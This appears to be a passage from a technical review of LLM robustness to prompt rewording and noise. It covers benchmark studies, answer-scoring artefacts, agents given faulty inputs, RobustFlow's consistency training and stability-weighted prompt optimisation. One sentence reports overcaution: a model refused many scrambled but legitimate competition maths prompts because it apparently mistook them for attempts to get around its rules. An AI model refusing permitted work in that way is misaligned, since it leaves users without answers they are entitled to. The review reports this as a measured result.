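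Word-level damage lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 10 points, but the noise was heavy. The typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being altered, a rate few users would reach. Romanou and colleagues tested two models at several intensities and found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose, so one or two typos in a message should reduce accuracy much less. Extra spaces around punctuation, a milder change, lowered Claude's accuracy by 0.2 points.

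The paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and all three kinds of paraphrase raised the accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may really be robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into standard language. If the second explanation is right, rewordings by people would lower accuracy more than these paraphrases did.

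GPT-5 is a doubtful exception because it ran in minimal thinking mode, with very little reasoning before each answer. Romanou and colleagues treat its scores as a lower bound on what it can do under perturbation. Its paraphrase loss of 5.7 points also has a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4, so it depends heavily on which benchmarks are averaged. They tested directly whether reasoning helps Claude Opus 4.5. Under the three most damaging word-level perturbations, it lost 2.8 points when it answered at once and 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step.

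A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though some of these were only swaps between two models with similar scores. Rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, better reflects the size of the change. Without solved examples in the prompt, it was 0.63 to 0.67 for newlines and quotation marks but 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases.

In Romanou and colleagues' variance split, wording accounted for about half of the total variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. It accounted for over half on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks. These shares look large beside the losses in the table because the questions a model gains and loses cancel out in an average. A model with 75% accuracy has a total variance of $0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.19$. If wording causes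 half of it, $p(1-p)$ averages about 0.094, where $p$ is the probability that the model answers a random version of a given question correctly. The model then gets one of two random versions right and the other wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$, which averages about 19%. That figure includes the effects of the harsh padding and any chance variation between runs, so ordinary rewording probably changes far fewer answers.

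### Losses caused by strict answer matching

Some measured losses may come from the scoring software. If a reworded prompt leads a model to write "The answer is oxygen" where the software expects "(B)", the software marks a correct answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises this way. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Where they could, they scored the results twice, with the usual automatic rules and with an LLM judge that compared the meaning of each answer with the correct one.

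Under the usual scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation cannot be that far apart; 1.7 points would fit.) The judge raised the average rank correlation between templates, for four open-weight models, from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on a harder subset of GPQA. It made almost no difference on the MATH benchmark, where the automatic rules already recognised algebraically equal answers.

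People then marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. The share was 88% on short factual questions, 68% on MATH and 52% on the GPQA subset. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, but on the other 27% of questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The matching problem can explain most of the swings in average scores on multiple-choice tests without explaining all the instability on single questions.

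Brittlebench is open to the same objection, since its software reads only the letter that the model places in a marked field. But when Romanou and colleagues compared Claude with and without step-by-step reasoning, they left out questions with unreadable answers, and Claude still lost 2.4 to 2.8 points under three perturbations. In the main results, it lost 4.3 to 6.5 points under the same three. Unreadable answers may account for some of that difference, although the two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently.

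In a pipeline, a badly formatted answer can be a failure even if its content is correct. If the next step extracts the program from a code block, it can't use a correct program that appears elsewhere in the reply. A developer should therefore use a lenient judge for answers that people will read, and strict matching for outputs that other software has to parse.

### Code scored by execution

Benchmarks that run the generated code avoid most disputes about whether an output matches the reference answer. *ReCode*, an early robustness benchmark of this kind, found that CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J were most sensitive to syntax perturbations. These models are several generations behind current ones.

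Romanou and colleagues ran two newer models on HumanEval. Word-level perturbations lowered Qwen3-32B from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3-70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. Answer matching did not cause these drops, but they are weak evidence of how well the models understood the tasks, because the models copied the damaged words into their programs. After a perturbation had split words in the prompt, one program contained the line `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which has the right logic but cannot run. A HumanEval prompt includes the opening lines of the function, so the perturbations damage code as well as English. Padding, which leaves the words intact, lowered Qwen's score by 6.5 points and Llama's by 10.8, and augmentation lowered them by 19.5 and 7.4.

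*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of wording and missing information separately, on much larger tasks. It used 381 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks in which an agent has to change an existing software project and success is judged by the project's tests. GPT-5.4 rewrote each request in the casual style of real users, leaving code and error messages unchanged. Further versions removed one kind of information at a time. The study ran four models three times on each version.

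Casual rewording alone changed the share of bug reports solved by 0.0 points on average and lowered the share of feature requests solved by 1.8 points. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. Removing reproduction steps, environment details and miscellaneous facts from bug reports lowered the share solved by 1.8 points in total. When Kim and colleagues also removed the sentence describing the desired behaviour, the share fell by 8.0 points, and the drop was significant for all four models. Removing the motivation from feature requests lowered the share solved by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant for only one model.

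These results support Hua and colleagues on ordinary rewording, because its effect nearly disappears when scoring is based on tests. The effect may still not be zero, since one model lost 3.9 points on reworded feature requests, and with fewer than 200 requests of each type, the experiment could have missed losses of a few points.

Of 718 prompts that developers had sent to coding agents, 88% contained little beyond a statement of the problem. Kim and colleagues built a version of the benchmark with the same mix of information, and the average solve rate of seven models was 6.4 points lower than on the original text. The loss reached 9.1 points for bug reports. Most models also took slightly more steps, but not enough to make up for the missing information. A stability term that rewards equal results across rewordings could recover very little of this loss, because the request leaves out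 a fact the agent needs. The agent would have to work out the desired behaviour from the project or ask the user.

In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) looked for the smallest change in a task description that makes the generated code wrong. They found lower robustness on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading, so results on short HumanEval problems may not carry over to harder code. Their models, including Codex and Llama 2, are old, and neither they nor Kim and colleagues tested the strongest models available, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

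### Mathematics with new wording or new numbers

Studies of mathematical reasoning often change a problem's numbers as well as its wording. Changing a number changes the correct answer, so it is not a perturbation in the sense used here. A model can fail on the new version because it makes an arithmetic error or because it had memorised the original problem. In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues altered names, numbers and intermediate steps in school word problems and found the models of the time highly sensitive to the changes. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) criticises this design because changing several things at once makes it hard to tell what caused the loss. Its variations change only the language and keep the numbers, logic and answer fixed, as a teacher might when reusing a problem.

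Newer models lose little on GSM-Symbolic. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, on 1,000 pairs of original and modified problems. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the modified problems. It solved the original but failed the modified version in 1.8% of pairs, so the reverse must have happened in about 0.5%. Two methods in which the model wrote and ran Python code were slightly less robust, but the differences were not significant.

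*RePro* (2026) rewrites problems from MATH and checks the new versions with formal proofs. The drop in accuracy on a problem barely correlated with how much its wording or numbers had changed. It correlated weakly and positively with the length of the solution and the proof, which suggests that part of the drop comes from problems that need longer arguments. Models did better on some of the hardest problems after the rewrite.

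Romanou and colleagues perturbed problems from GSM8K, the school maths set from which GSM-Symbolic derives, without changing the numbers in them, and the results were erratic. Padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3-70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Both clean scores are low for models of this size on school arithmetic. The scoring may have missed correct answers in an unexpected format. If so, part of these changes would be the kind of artefact that Hua and colleagues describe.

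Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, also left the mathematics unchanged but made the text much harder to read. They applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American competition for school students. These included reversing the letters in every word, mixing two problems together and writing the text in zigzags across a grid. The prompt nearly always explained how to recover the original. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% and 47% for two open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to get around its rules.

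These losses are a poor guide to everyday requests, because few users write in zigzags. They also include answers that reached the token limit, which Golikov and colleagues counted as failures. All the models performed relatively well on word substitutions, such as added double negatives, which are the closest of the 13 perturbations to ordinary rewording.

### Agents working with faulty information

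An agent on a long task depends on more text than the user's request. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered one of four sources at a time: the request, the written procedures for the task, the context carried over from earlier work, or the tool descriptions. It removed needed information, added irrelevant information or replaced correct information with false information, which makes 12 combinations of source and change. When information was missing, the agent could still succeed by asking a simulated user for it.

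Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once in their original form and once under each combination. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its grader gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks that span several software applications, and its grader gives credit only for complete success. The table shows six of the models and the average of all ten.

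| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Average of ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

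When inputs were perturbed, the ten models lost an average of 22% of their clean score on APEX-Agents and 26% on Toolathlon. The figures for single models are less certain, because each clean score comes from one run on each of 25 tasks. One Toolathlon task is worth 4 points, and a lucky clean run makes the loss under perturbation look bigger. But luck is unlikely to explain why all ten models lost on both benchmarks. More capable models tended to lose less, though with ten models the trend was not statistically significant. A model's robustness ranking on one benchmark hardly predicted its ranking on the other.

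Of the three changes, only irrelevant additions leave the agent with everything it needs, so they come closest to a perturbation in the strict sense. They also did the most damage on APEX-Agents, averaged over the five models for which Xu, Han and colleagues could compare all combinations. A pipeline optimised for stability might recover some of this loss by learning to ignore the irrelevant material. On Toolathlon, most of the damage came from information missing from the user's request, as in the coding tasks of Kim and colleagues.

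Small errors in tool descriptions can do more harm than obvious faults such as a missing tool. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21 points over 19 cases, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about 5. A tool with a false description still runs, so the agent doesn't get the error message that a call to a missing tool would produce.

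Success rates also leave out the extra tokens that agents use to recover. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded under perturbation, it used 73% more tokens on average than in successful clean runs. The median hardly changed, so a small number of very long runs caused the increase. Over all runs, including failed ones, it completed 44% fewer tasks per million tokens. Xu, Han and colleagues measured this for only one model. On the coding tasks of Kim and colleagues, cost rose by about 6% for the models that cost more.

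Xu, Han and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed under perturbation after succeeding on the clean task. In 27 of them, the agent never said that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and it never raised the possibility in any of the 30 that its instructions, context or tools had been altered. In 13 runs, its first visible mistake was to accept a false value and use it in later steps. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice a problem and recover. It also covers little of this model's loss on APEX-Agents. Only ten of the 30 runs come from that benchmark, where the model's score fell by 41 points over 300 runs. That fall is equivalent to more than 120 full successes, so most of it must have been partial credit or come from runs they did not read.

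## Training a workflow generator to give consistent workflows

Most of those tests perturbed the text given to a fixed model or agent. With a query-level method, rewording the request can also add or remove steps in the workflow itself. Xu and colleagues built RobustFlow to prevent this by training a workflow generator to write the same workflow however a user words the request. In their most controlled comparison, on the MBPP coding tasks, RobustFlow's clean accuracy was 4.9 points lower than that of a generator trained only on task scores.

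### One workflow for each request

Zhang and colleagues explain that AFlow, a task-level method, searches a tree in which every node holds a complete workflow. The search can also return to a blank template in any round, which keeps it from settling too early on one design. In *FlowReasoner*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that AFlow returns a single workflow, which cannot adapt to the individual request. But a developer can't simply run such a search for each request, because the search needs a set of example tasks to score candidate workflows.

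Query-level methods train a model to write a workflow for each request. FlowReasoner, whose larger version has 14 billion parameters, first learns to imitate about 1,400 examples from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing tests and further terms for complexity and diversity. Given a new request, it writes a workflow, runs it on test cases and revises it, repeating this for ten rounds.

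Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ScoreFlow*, train a smaller generator, Llama-3.1-8B, on comparisons. For each training task, the generator writes eight workflows, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, acts as the executor, the model that carries out the steps. On coding tasks, a workflow's score $s$ is the share of three runs that solve the task. Two workflows with different scores form a pair, with a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, and training makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. The usual method for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Because the scores are noisy, Wang and colleagues developed a variant, Score-DPO, which draws each pair with a probability proportional to $(s_w - s_l)^3$ and minimises

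$$-\log \sigma\big(s_w r_w - (1 - s_l)\, r_l\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure, on a log scale, how far training has raised the probability of each workflow. Training is 27 times as likely to draw a pair with scores of 1 and 0 as a pair with scores of 2/3 and 1/3, so it relies mostly on pairs with clearly different scores.

Writing a workflow for each request can raise benchmark scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, ScoreFlow, which does this, averaged 85.3% over six benchmarks, compared with 80.6% for AFlow. Its lead was more than 8 points on both MATH and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), but only 3.0 points on HumanEval and 1.8 on MBPP. However, ScoreFlow's training does not compare the workflows for two wordings of the same request.

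### Scoring the similarity of two workflows

Xu and colleagues took 1,255 tasks from six benchmarks of code, mathematics and question answering. Each task has its original instruction and five variants: a paraphrase, a version with added requirements, and versions with light, moderate and heavy noise. That makes 7,530 instructions, for which they collected 31,889 workflows.

The paper's main text describes the noise as random word edits, but its published prompts for MBPP have an LLM add slang and misspellings. The LLM is told to leave the code alone and keep at least one clear sentence that states the task. One heavy-noise version includes the words "those two numbeers differ at just one bit position or nah, ya feel?", which a person can still read easily. Even heavy noise on MBPP may therefore remove little information, despite a nominal rate of 60–80%.

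Adding requirements changes an instruction more than paraphrasing it does. For the same request, the new version specifies how to handle invalid inputs and names the algorithm, which reveals most of the solution. Xu and colleagues also compared the instructions' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning. Paraphrases stayed close to the originals, while added requirements shifted the embeddings in a consistent direction.

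To compare two workflows, they first convert both to graphs, in which a loop becomes several parallel copies of the same step. A text-similarity model then matches steps with similar descriptions. The node score depends on $l$, the length of the longest sequence of matched steps that appears in the same order in both workflows. The steps in this sequence need not be adjacent. If the workflows have $n_1$ and $n_2$ steps, the shares $l/n_1$ and $l/n_2$ serve as recall and precision, and their harmonic mean (the F1 score) simplifies to

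$$\text{node score} = \frac{2l}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

The graph score compares dependencies. It lists every pair of matched steps in which one leads to the other, directly or through other matched steps, and computes F1 from the pairs that the two workflows share. Both scores resemble those in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao et al., 2025), which used subsequence and subgraph matching to grade how well LLMs write workflows. Xu and colleagues instead compare a generator's workflows with the one it produced for the original wording.

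In the coding pipeline from the beginning, suppose the original request leads to a workflow with four steps in a row: plan, write, test, revise. The table shows the scores for four workflows that a reworded request might produce.

| Workflow for the reworded request | Node score | Graph score |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, write, test, revise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Write, test, revise | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Plan, write, revise, test | 0.75 | 0.83 |
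| Plan, three parallel drafts, vote, test, revise | 0.73 | 0.50 |

In the second row, three steps keep their order, so the node score is $2 \times 3/(4+3) = 0.86$. The graph score stays at 1 because it ignores steps without a match, such as the planner. In the third row, the longest ordered sequence again has three steps, but each workflow has four, so the node score is 0.75. The original workflow has six dependencies (plan before write, plan before test, and so on). The new one keeps five and reverses the sixth, so precision and recall are both 5/6.

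The last workflow has seven steps, four of them matched in order, which gives $8/11 = 0.73$. Its graph score is lower because the published formula counts only links between two matched steps. The vote has no match, so writing and testing are no longer connected. Only two of the six original dependencies remain, so recall is 1/3, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.50.

These scores do not match the workflows' likely effect on the programs. The third workflow revises the program before any test has produced an error message, and it cannot repair a program that then fails. The last one has the lowest scores, although it writes three drafts and chooses among them, which would probably help. The workflows that Xu and colleagues publish for the one-bit request also differ in harmless ways. The original wording led to three drafts, the version with added requirements to two, and the version with light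 noise to a workflow that tests all three drafts before the vote.

### Two stages of training

RobustFlow's training starts from FLORA-Bench, an existing collection of instructions paired with workflows. Xu and colleagues rewrite each instruction in several ways but keep its workflow, then fine-tune the generator (Qwen3-32B in the main experiments) to produce that workflow from every version. This stage teaches the generator to write workflows that run and gives it examples in which rewording the instruction doesn't change the workflow.

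For the next stage, self-consistency preference optimisation (ScPO), the generator writes several workflows for every version of a request, and all of them go into one pool. Software converts the workflows to graphs and counts how often each structure occurs. A workflow $w$ then receives the preference score

$$R(w) = s(w) + \lambda\,\frac{v(w)}{N},$$

where $s(w)$ estimates how well it performs when executed, $v(w)$ is the number of workflows in the pool with the same structure, $N$ is the size of the pool and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the vote. The workflows with the highest and lowest scores form the pair for preference training. The updated generator writes a new pool, and the process repeats.

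Suppose a pool of 12 workflows contains one structure six times, with an execution score of 0.8, and another structure once, with a score of 0.9. Their preference scores are $0.8 + 0.5\lambda$ and $0.9 + 0.083\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 0.24, training favours the structure that the generator already writes often over the rarer one that executes better. Xu and colleagues describe the rule as "score-first, vote-second", which suggests that the vote should mostly decide between workflows of similar quality.

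Such ties are probably common, since many different workflows can solve an easy coding task. ScPO uses the vote to choose one of them. Score-DPO forms no pair from two workflows with equal scores, so it doesn't train the generator to prefer either, and a small change in wording may make the generator switch from one to the other.

### How consistent the workflows became

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, reported stability of 40–70% for existing methods and 70–90% for RobustFlow. In a later revision, RobustFlow's average scores over the five types of variant are between 0.72 and 0.89, the highest of any tested system in every setting. Training on the same types of variant gave RobustFlow an advantage, so Xu and colleagues also tested two types it had not seen, difficult paraphrases and changes of format, on question-answering tasks.

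| System | Unchanged instruction, six benchmarks | Difficult paraphrases, question answering | Format changes, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| ScoreFlow | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| RobustFlow | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

RobustFlow's lead on the unseen types is good evidence that it learned more than the variants in its training data. This training also improved consistency in smaller versions of the generator, down to 1.7 billion parameters, and in one based on Llama-3.1-8B.

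But wording explains only part of the difference. When the systems received the same instruction again at temperature zero, AFlow still scored only 0.60, because its search can produce a different workflow each time. RobustFlow leads AFlow by 0.37 on unchanged instructions and by 0.36 on difficult paraphrases. The two columns cover different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but most of this lead seems to come from removing variation between runs. ScoreFlow's problem looks more like sensitivity to wording, since it scored 0.81 on unchanged instructions and 0.25 on difficult paraphrases.

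Xu and colleagues also seem to have repeated AFlow's whole search for every instruction, since they list 50,316 tokens and 1,394 seconds of workflow generation per query. Developers normally search once and keep the result. They would then have the same workflow for every wording, so the low scores would apply only if they ran the search again.

AFlow seems to fall back on a generic workflow under heavy noise. This workflow can score well on consistency only if AFlow's workflow for the original wording was already fairly generic. RobustFlow could in principle owe some of its consistency to generic workflows too. Xu and colleagues say that it preserves task-specific structure, but consistency scores alone can't confirm this. One would also have to check that its workflows for unrelated requests still differ.

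A more important gap is that the main paper reports task accuracy only for the original requests, so it doesn't show whether RobustFlow solves more tasks than ScoreFlow when requests are reworded. RobustFlow's higher consistency doesn't settle this, because two similar graphs can contain different prompts and produce different programs. Developers therefore can't weigh any gain in accuracy on reworded requests against the loss on the original ones.

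### The gap to FlowReasoner

Xu and colleagues report that RobustFlow's average task score was 87.79, which is 6.92 points below FlowReasoner's. They describe this loss of clean accuracy as a moderate effect of training for robustness. FlowReasoner's published scores are 97.26% on HumanEval and 92.15% on MBPP, and their average of 94.71, after rounding, gives the same 6.92-point gap. The comparison therefore covers only these two coding benchmarks, with no mathematics or question answering.

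However, Gao and colleagues obtained those scores with o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model, as the executor, while RobustFlow used GPT-4o-mini. They also tested FlowReasoner with GPT-4o-mini. The table also includes ScoreFlow and AFlow results from Wang and colleagues' tests. RobustFlow's HumanEval score is calculated from its average and its 81.90% on MBPP.

| System | Executor | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
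|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowReasoner | o1-mini | 97.3% | 92.2% | 94.7% |
| ScoreFlow | GPT-4o-mini | 95.9% | 84.7% | 90.3% |
| FlowReasoner | GPT-4o-mini | 94.5% | 82.3% | 88.4% |
| AFlow | GPT-4o-mini | 92.9% | 82.9% | 87.9% |
| RobustFlow | GPT-4o-mini | 93.7% | 81.9% | 87.8% |

With the same executor, FlowReasoner's lead shrinks from 6.9 points to 0.6. Nearly all of the original gap in accuracy therefore comes from the stronger executor, not from robustness.

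ScoreFlow's lead of 2.5 points is larger but also hard to interpret, because the generators have different sizes and training data, and the results come from separate papers. Even the same system can score differently in different papers. AFlow scores 92.9% on HumanEval in the tests by Wang and colleagues and 94.2% in the table by Gao and colleagues. FlowReasoner also learns from test results while it revises each workflow. None of these comparisons changes only the training objective, so they cannot show how much training for consistency reduces accuracy.

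### What the MBPP ablation measures

Xu and colleagues came much closer to isolating the effect of the objective in an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method at a time. All five generators start from the same base model, and the table shows their results on MBPP.

| Training | Node score | Graph score | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base generator) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 71.28% |
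| Fine-tuning only | 0.66 | 0.66 | 83.87% |
| ScPO only | 0.76 | 0.79 | 75.09% |
| Fine-tuning, then Score-DPO | 0.49 | 0.53 | 86.82% |
| Fine-tuning, then ScPO (RobustFlow) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 81.90% |

The last two rows allow a direct estimate of how much accuracy is lost by adding votes to the training. Both generators had the same fine-tuning, and then one learned from execution scores alone while the other learned from execution scores and votes. The generator that used votes scored 4.9 points lower on clean accuracy, but 0.39 higher on the node score and 0.32 higher on the graph score. RobustFlow's two consistency scores equal the averages of its MBPP results over the five variants and the unchanged instruction, so they include one easy case.

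RobustFlow scored only 2.0 points lower than fine-tuning alone. The other 2.9 points are Score-DPO's gain over fine-tuning, which ScPO did not achieve. Wang and colleagues found a similar gain in their own tests, where Score-DPO scored 84.7% on MBPP and fine-tuning scored 82.0%, so the Score-DPO result in the ablation is less likely to be due to chance.

Score-DPO's gain came with a loss of consistency. The node score fell from 0.66 to 0.49, below that of the untrained generator. This may be because training on scores makes the generator react more strongly to details of the request. Wang and colleagues present such adaptation as a strength, using the example of two school maths problems that needed different workflows to be answered correctly. A generator that adapts to such differences may also react to differences in wording that don't matter.

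Even so, the table shows no fixed trade-off between consistency and accuracy. For each 0.1 gain in node score, RobustFlow lost about 1.3 points of accuracy relative to Score-DPO and about 0.9 relative to fine-tuning alone. Without prior fine-tuning, ScPO raised accuracy by 3.8 points and also improved both consistency scores. But that generator is worse than RobustFlow on all three measures, so a developer would have no reason to choose it. Of the five generators, only fine-tuning alone, Score-DPO and RobustFlow are on the Pareto front, because each of the other two is worse than one of these on every measure.

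The 4.9 points may also include effects unrelated to the vote. ScPO pools workflows from different wordings and trains only on the best and worst of them, while Score-DPO uses many pairs and weights them by their scores. ScPO's loss function also has an extra term that keeps the preferred workflow probable. Running ScPO with $\lambda = 0$ would have removed only the vote and left these differences in place. The selection argument doesn't guarantee a loss here, because it assumes a common set of candidates and the two generators learned from different workflows. The ablation has no error bars, and chance can move a score by a point or two on a benchmark of this size, so the loss of 2.0 points against fine-tuning is much less certain than the 4.9 against Score-DPO.

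### Running costs and the case for longer workflows

RobustFlow's workflows are also more expensive to run. The table gives the training time and the average costs per request from Xu and colleagues.

| System | Training, GPU hours | Generation tokens | Generation time | Execution tokens | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 0 | 50,316 | 1,394 s | 9,568 | 242 s |
| ScoreFlow, 8B generator | 268 | 5,883 | 47 s | 3,199 | 108 s |
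| RobustFlow, 32B generator | 1,327 | 1,434 | 48 s | 6,035 | 216 s |

RobustFlow used 89% more execution tokens than ScoreFlow and took twice as long to execute a workflow. Including generation, a request took 264 seconds with RobustFlow and 155 with ScoreFlow. RobustFlow used fewer tokens in total because it uses fewer to generate the workflow, but execution tokens matter most to a developer who hosts the generator and pays an outside provider for the executor. An 8-billion-parameter RobustFlow reduces training to 473 GPU hours and generation to 21 seconds, but it doesn't reduce the extra cost of execution.

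Xu and colleagues defend the longer workflows by arguing that some competing systems write compact workflows that do well on standard benchmarks but leave out verification or error handling. In their view, RobustFlow gives up a little clean accuracy for reliability that the benchmarks don't measure. They base this on a qualitative reading of example workflows. The higher token use fits their description, since extra checks need extra model calls.

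The accuracy figures give the argument little support. If the added steps caught many errors, RobustFlow should have done better on HumanEval and MBPP, where a failed test counts against the program. It scored lower than ScoreFlow on both, despite using nearly twice as many execution tokens. At least one competing system also includes verification. One workflow that Gao and colleagues publish for FlowReasoner, for a task that involves generating, saving and plotting traffic data, tests each draft and makes up to three attempts, analysing the error after a failure. Its workflow for the simpler task of splitting a string into words is much shorter. RobustFlow's extra steps may still catch mistakes that the benchmarks' tests miss. Stricter tests could show this, as could accuracy on the reworded requests that RobustFlow was built to handle.

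A developer who only needs the workflow to stay the same can run AFlow's search once and keep the result, without any training. AFlow's published average on the two coding benchmarks is 87.9%, practically the same as RobustFlow's 87.8%, although AFlow's workflows use more tokens to execute. RobustFlow would have a clearer advantage on tasks where a separate workflow for each request helps most, such as MATH and HotpotQA, but the 87.8% average includes neither.

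## Prompt search that weighs accuracy against stability

RobustFlow differed from the generator trained only on task scores in more than its reward for consistency. Kolbeinsson and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same prompt optimiser for accuracy alone and then for accuracy and stability together, changing only the weights in its objective. With the stability term, the flip rate fell in eight of nine comparisons, and clean accuracy by 3.7 points on average.

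### The weighted objective

The optimiser looks for the prompt $P$ with the highest value of

$$J(P) = \lambda_{\text{perf}}\, F(P) + \lambda_{\text{stab}}\, S(P),$$

where $F(P)$ is accuracy and $S(P)$ is the negative of the flip rate. The accuracy-only version sets the weights to 1 and 0, and the joint version sets both to 0.5. One point of flip rate is then worth one point of accuracy, so a prompt that is 5 points less accurate wins if its flip rate is more than 5 points lower.

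Weighting flips and errors equally is simple, but nothing about the task makes them equally bad. The objective also penalises a change from a wrong answer to a right one as much as the reverse. An objective based on worst-case accuracy would penalise only wrong answers.

In each round, the software runs the current prompt on a set of labelled examples and records its accuracy. An LLM writes paraphrases of the prompt, and the software runs these on the same examples to measure the flip rate. It then collects the examples that were answered incorrectly and those whose answers changed most often. An LLM receives these examples, the current prompt and its scores, and proposes several new prompts. The best one replaces the current prompt only if it has a higher $J$. The search stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row bring no improvement.

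Feedback on unstable examples can also improve accuracy. Suppose a prompt asks whether a patient's chart supports the requested dose of a drug, and some charts name the drug without the dose. If the prompt doesn't cover this case, paraphrases of it may produce different answers. Once the failures given to the LLM include such charts, it can add a rule for them to the prompt. The answers will then agree more often, and accuracy will rise if the rule matches the clinicians' labels.

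Measuring a prompt's flip rate with three paraphrases takes four runs per example, while measuring accuracy alone takes one. The model's confidence takes less computation to measure, but it is a poor substitute for the flip rate. For the small medical model MedGemma 4B, Kolbeinsson and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between confidence and stability, which was not quite statistically significant.

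### Nine comparisons on medical records

Two of the three tasks come from MedAlign, a benchmark of instructions that clinicians wrote for electronic medical records. The applicability task is to decide whether a patient's chart supports an instruction, and the correctness task is to decide whether clinicians would accept another model's response. Both are binary. The third task is to pick one of six labels for the subtype of multiple sclerosis (MS) documented in internal neurology notes.

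Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested three models on each task. They ran both versions of the optimiser with three random seeds, using the same 50 examples and three paraphrases per prompt. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy-only result first and the joint result second, averaged over the seeds.

| Task | Model | Accuracy (%) | Change | Flip rate (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7 → 78.7 | −4.0 | 7.8 → 4.7 | −3.1 |
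| Applicability | Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3 → 52.7 | −10.6 | 30.9 → 3.6 | −27.3 |
| Applicability | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3 → 64.7 | −0.6 | 24.9 → 24.2 | −0.7 |
| Correctness | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0 → 65.3 | −2.7 | 8.9 → 1.8 | −7.1 |
| Correctness | Llama-4 Maverick | 60.7 → 57.3 | −3.4 | 22.9 → 16.9 | −6.0 |
| Correctness | GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0 → 53.3 | −4.7 | 45.3 → 26.2 | −19.1 |
| MS subtype | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 → 84.0 | +0.7 | 7.3 → 8.2 | +0.9 |
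| MS subtype | Llama-4 Maverick | 76.7 → 68.0 | −8.7 | 22.0 → 19.6 | −2.4 |
| MS subtype | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3 → 88.0 | +0.7 | 17.1 → 15.6 | −1.5 |

On average, the flip rate fell by 7.4 points and accuracy fell by about half as much. Llama-4 Maverick accounts for two thirds of the accuracy loss, with an average drop of 7.6 points, compared with 2.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Most of the individual changes in accuracy are too small to trust. A gain of 0.7 points is one more right answer in 150. Judging by the spread between seeds, the standard error is about 1.5 points for the 10.6-point loss and about 4 points for the 8.7-point loss. The 10.6-point loss is clearly real for these 50 examples. No other change is as large as twice its standard error. The average change is better supported because seven of the nine changes are losses, but the models share the same few examples.

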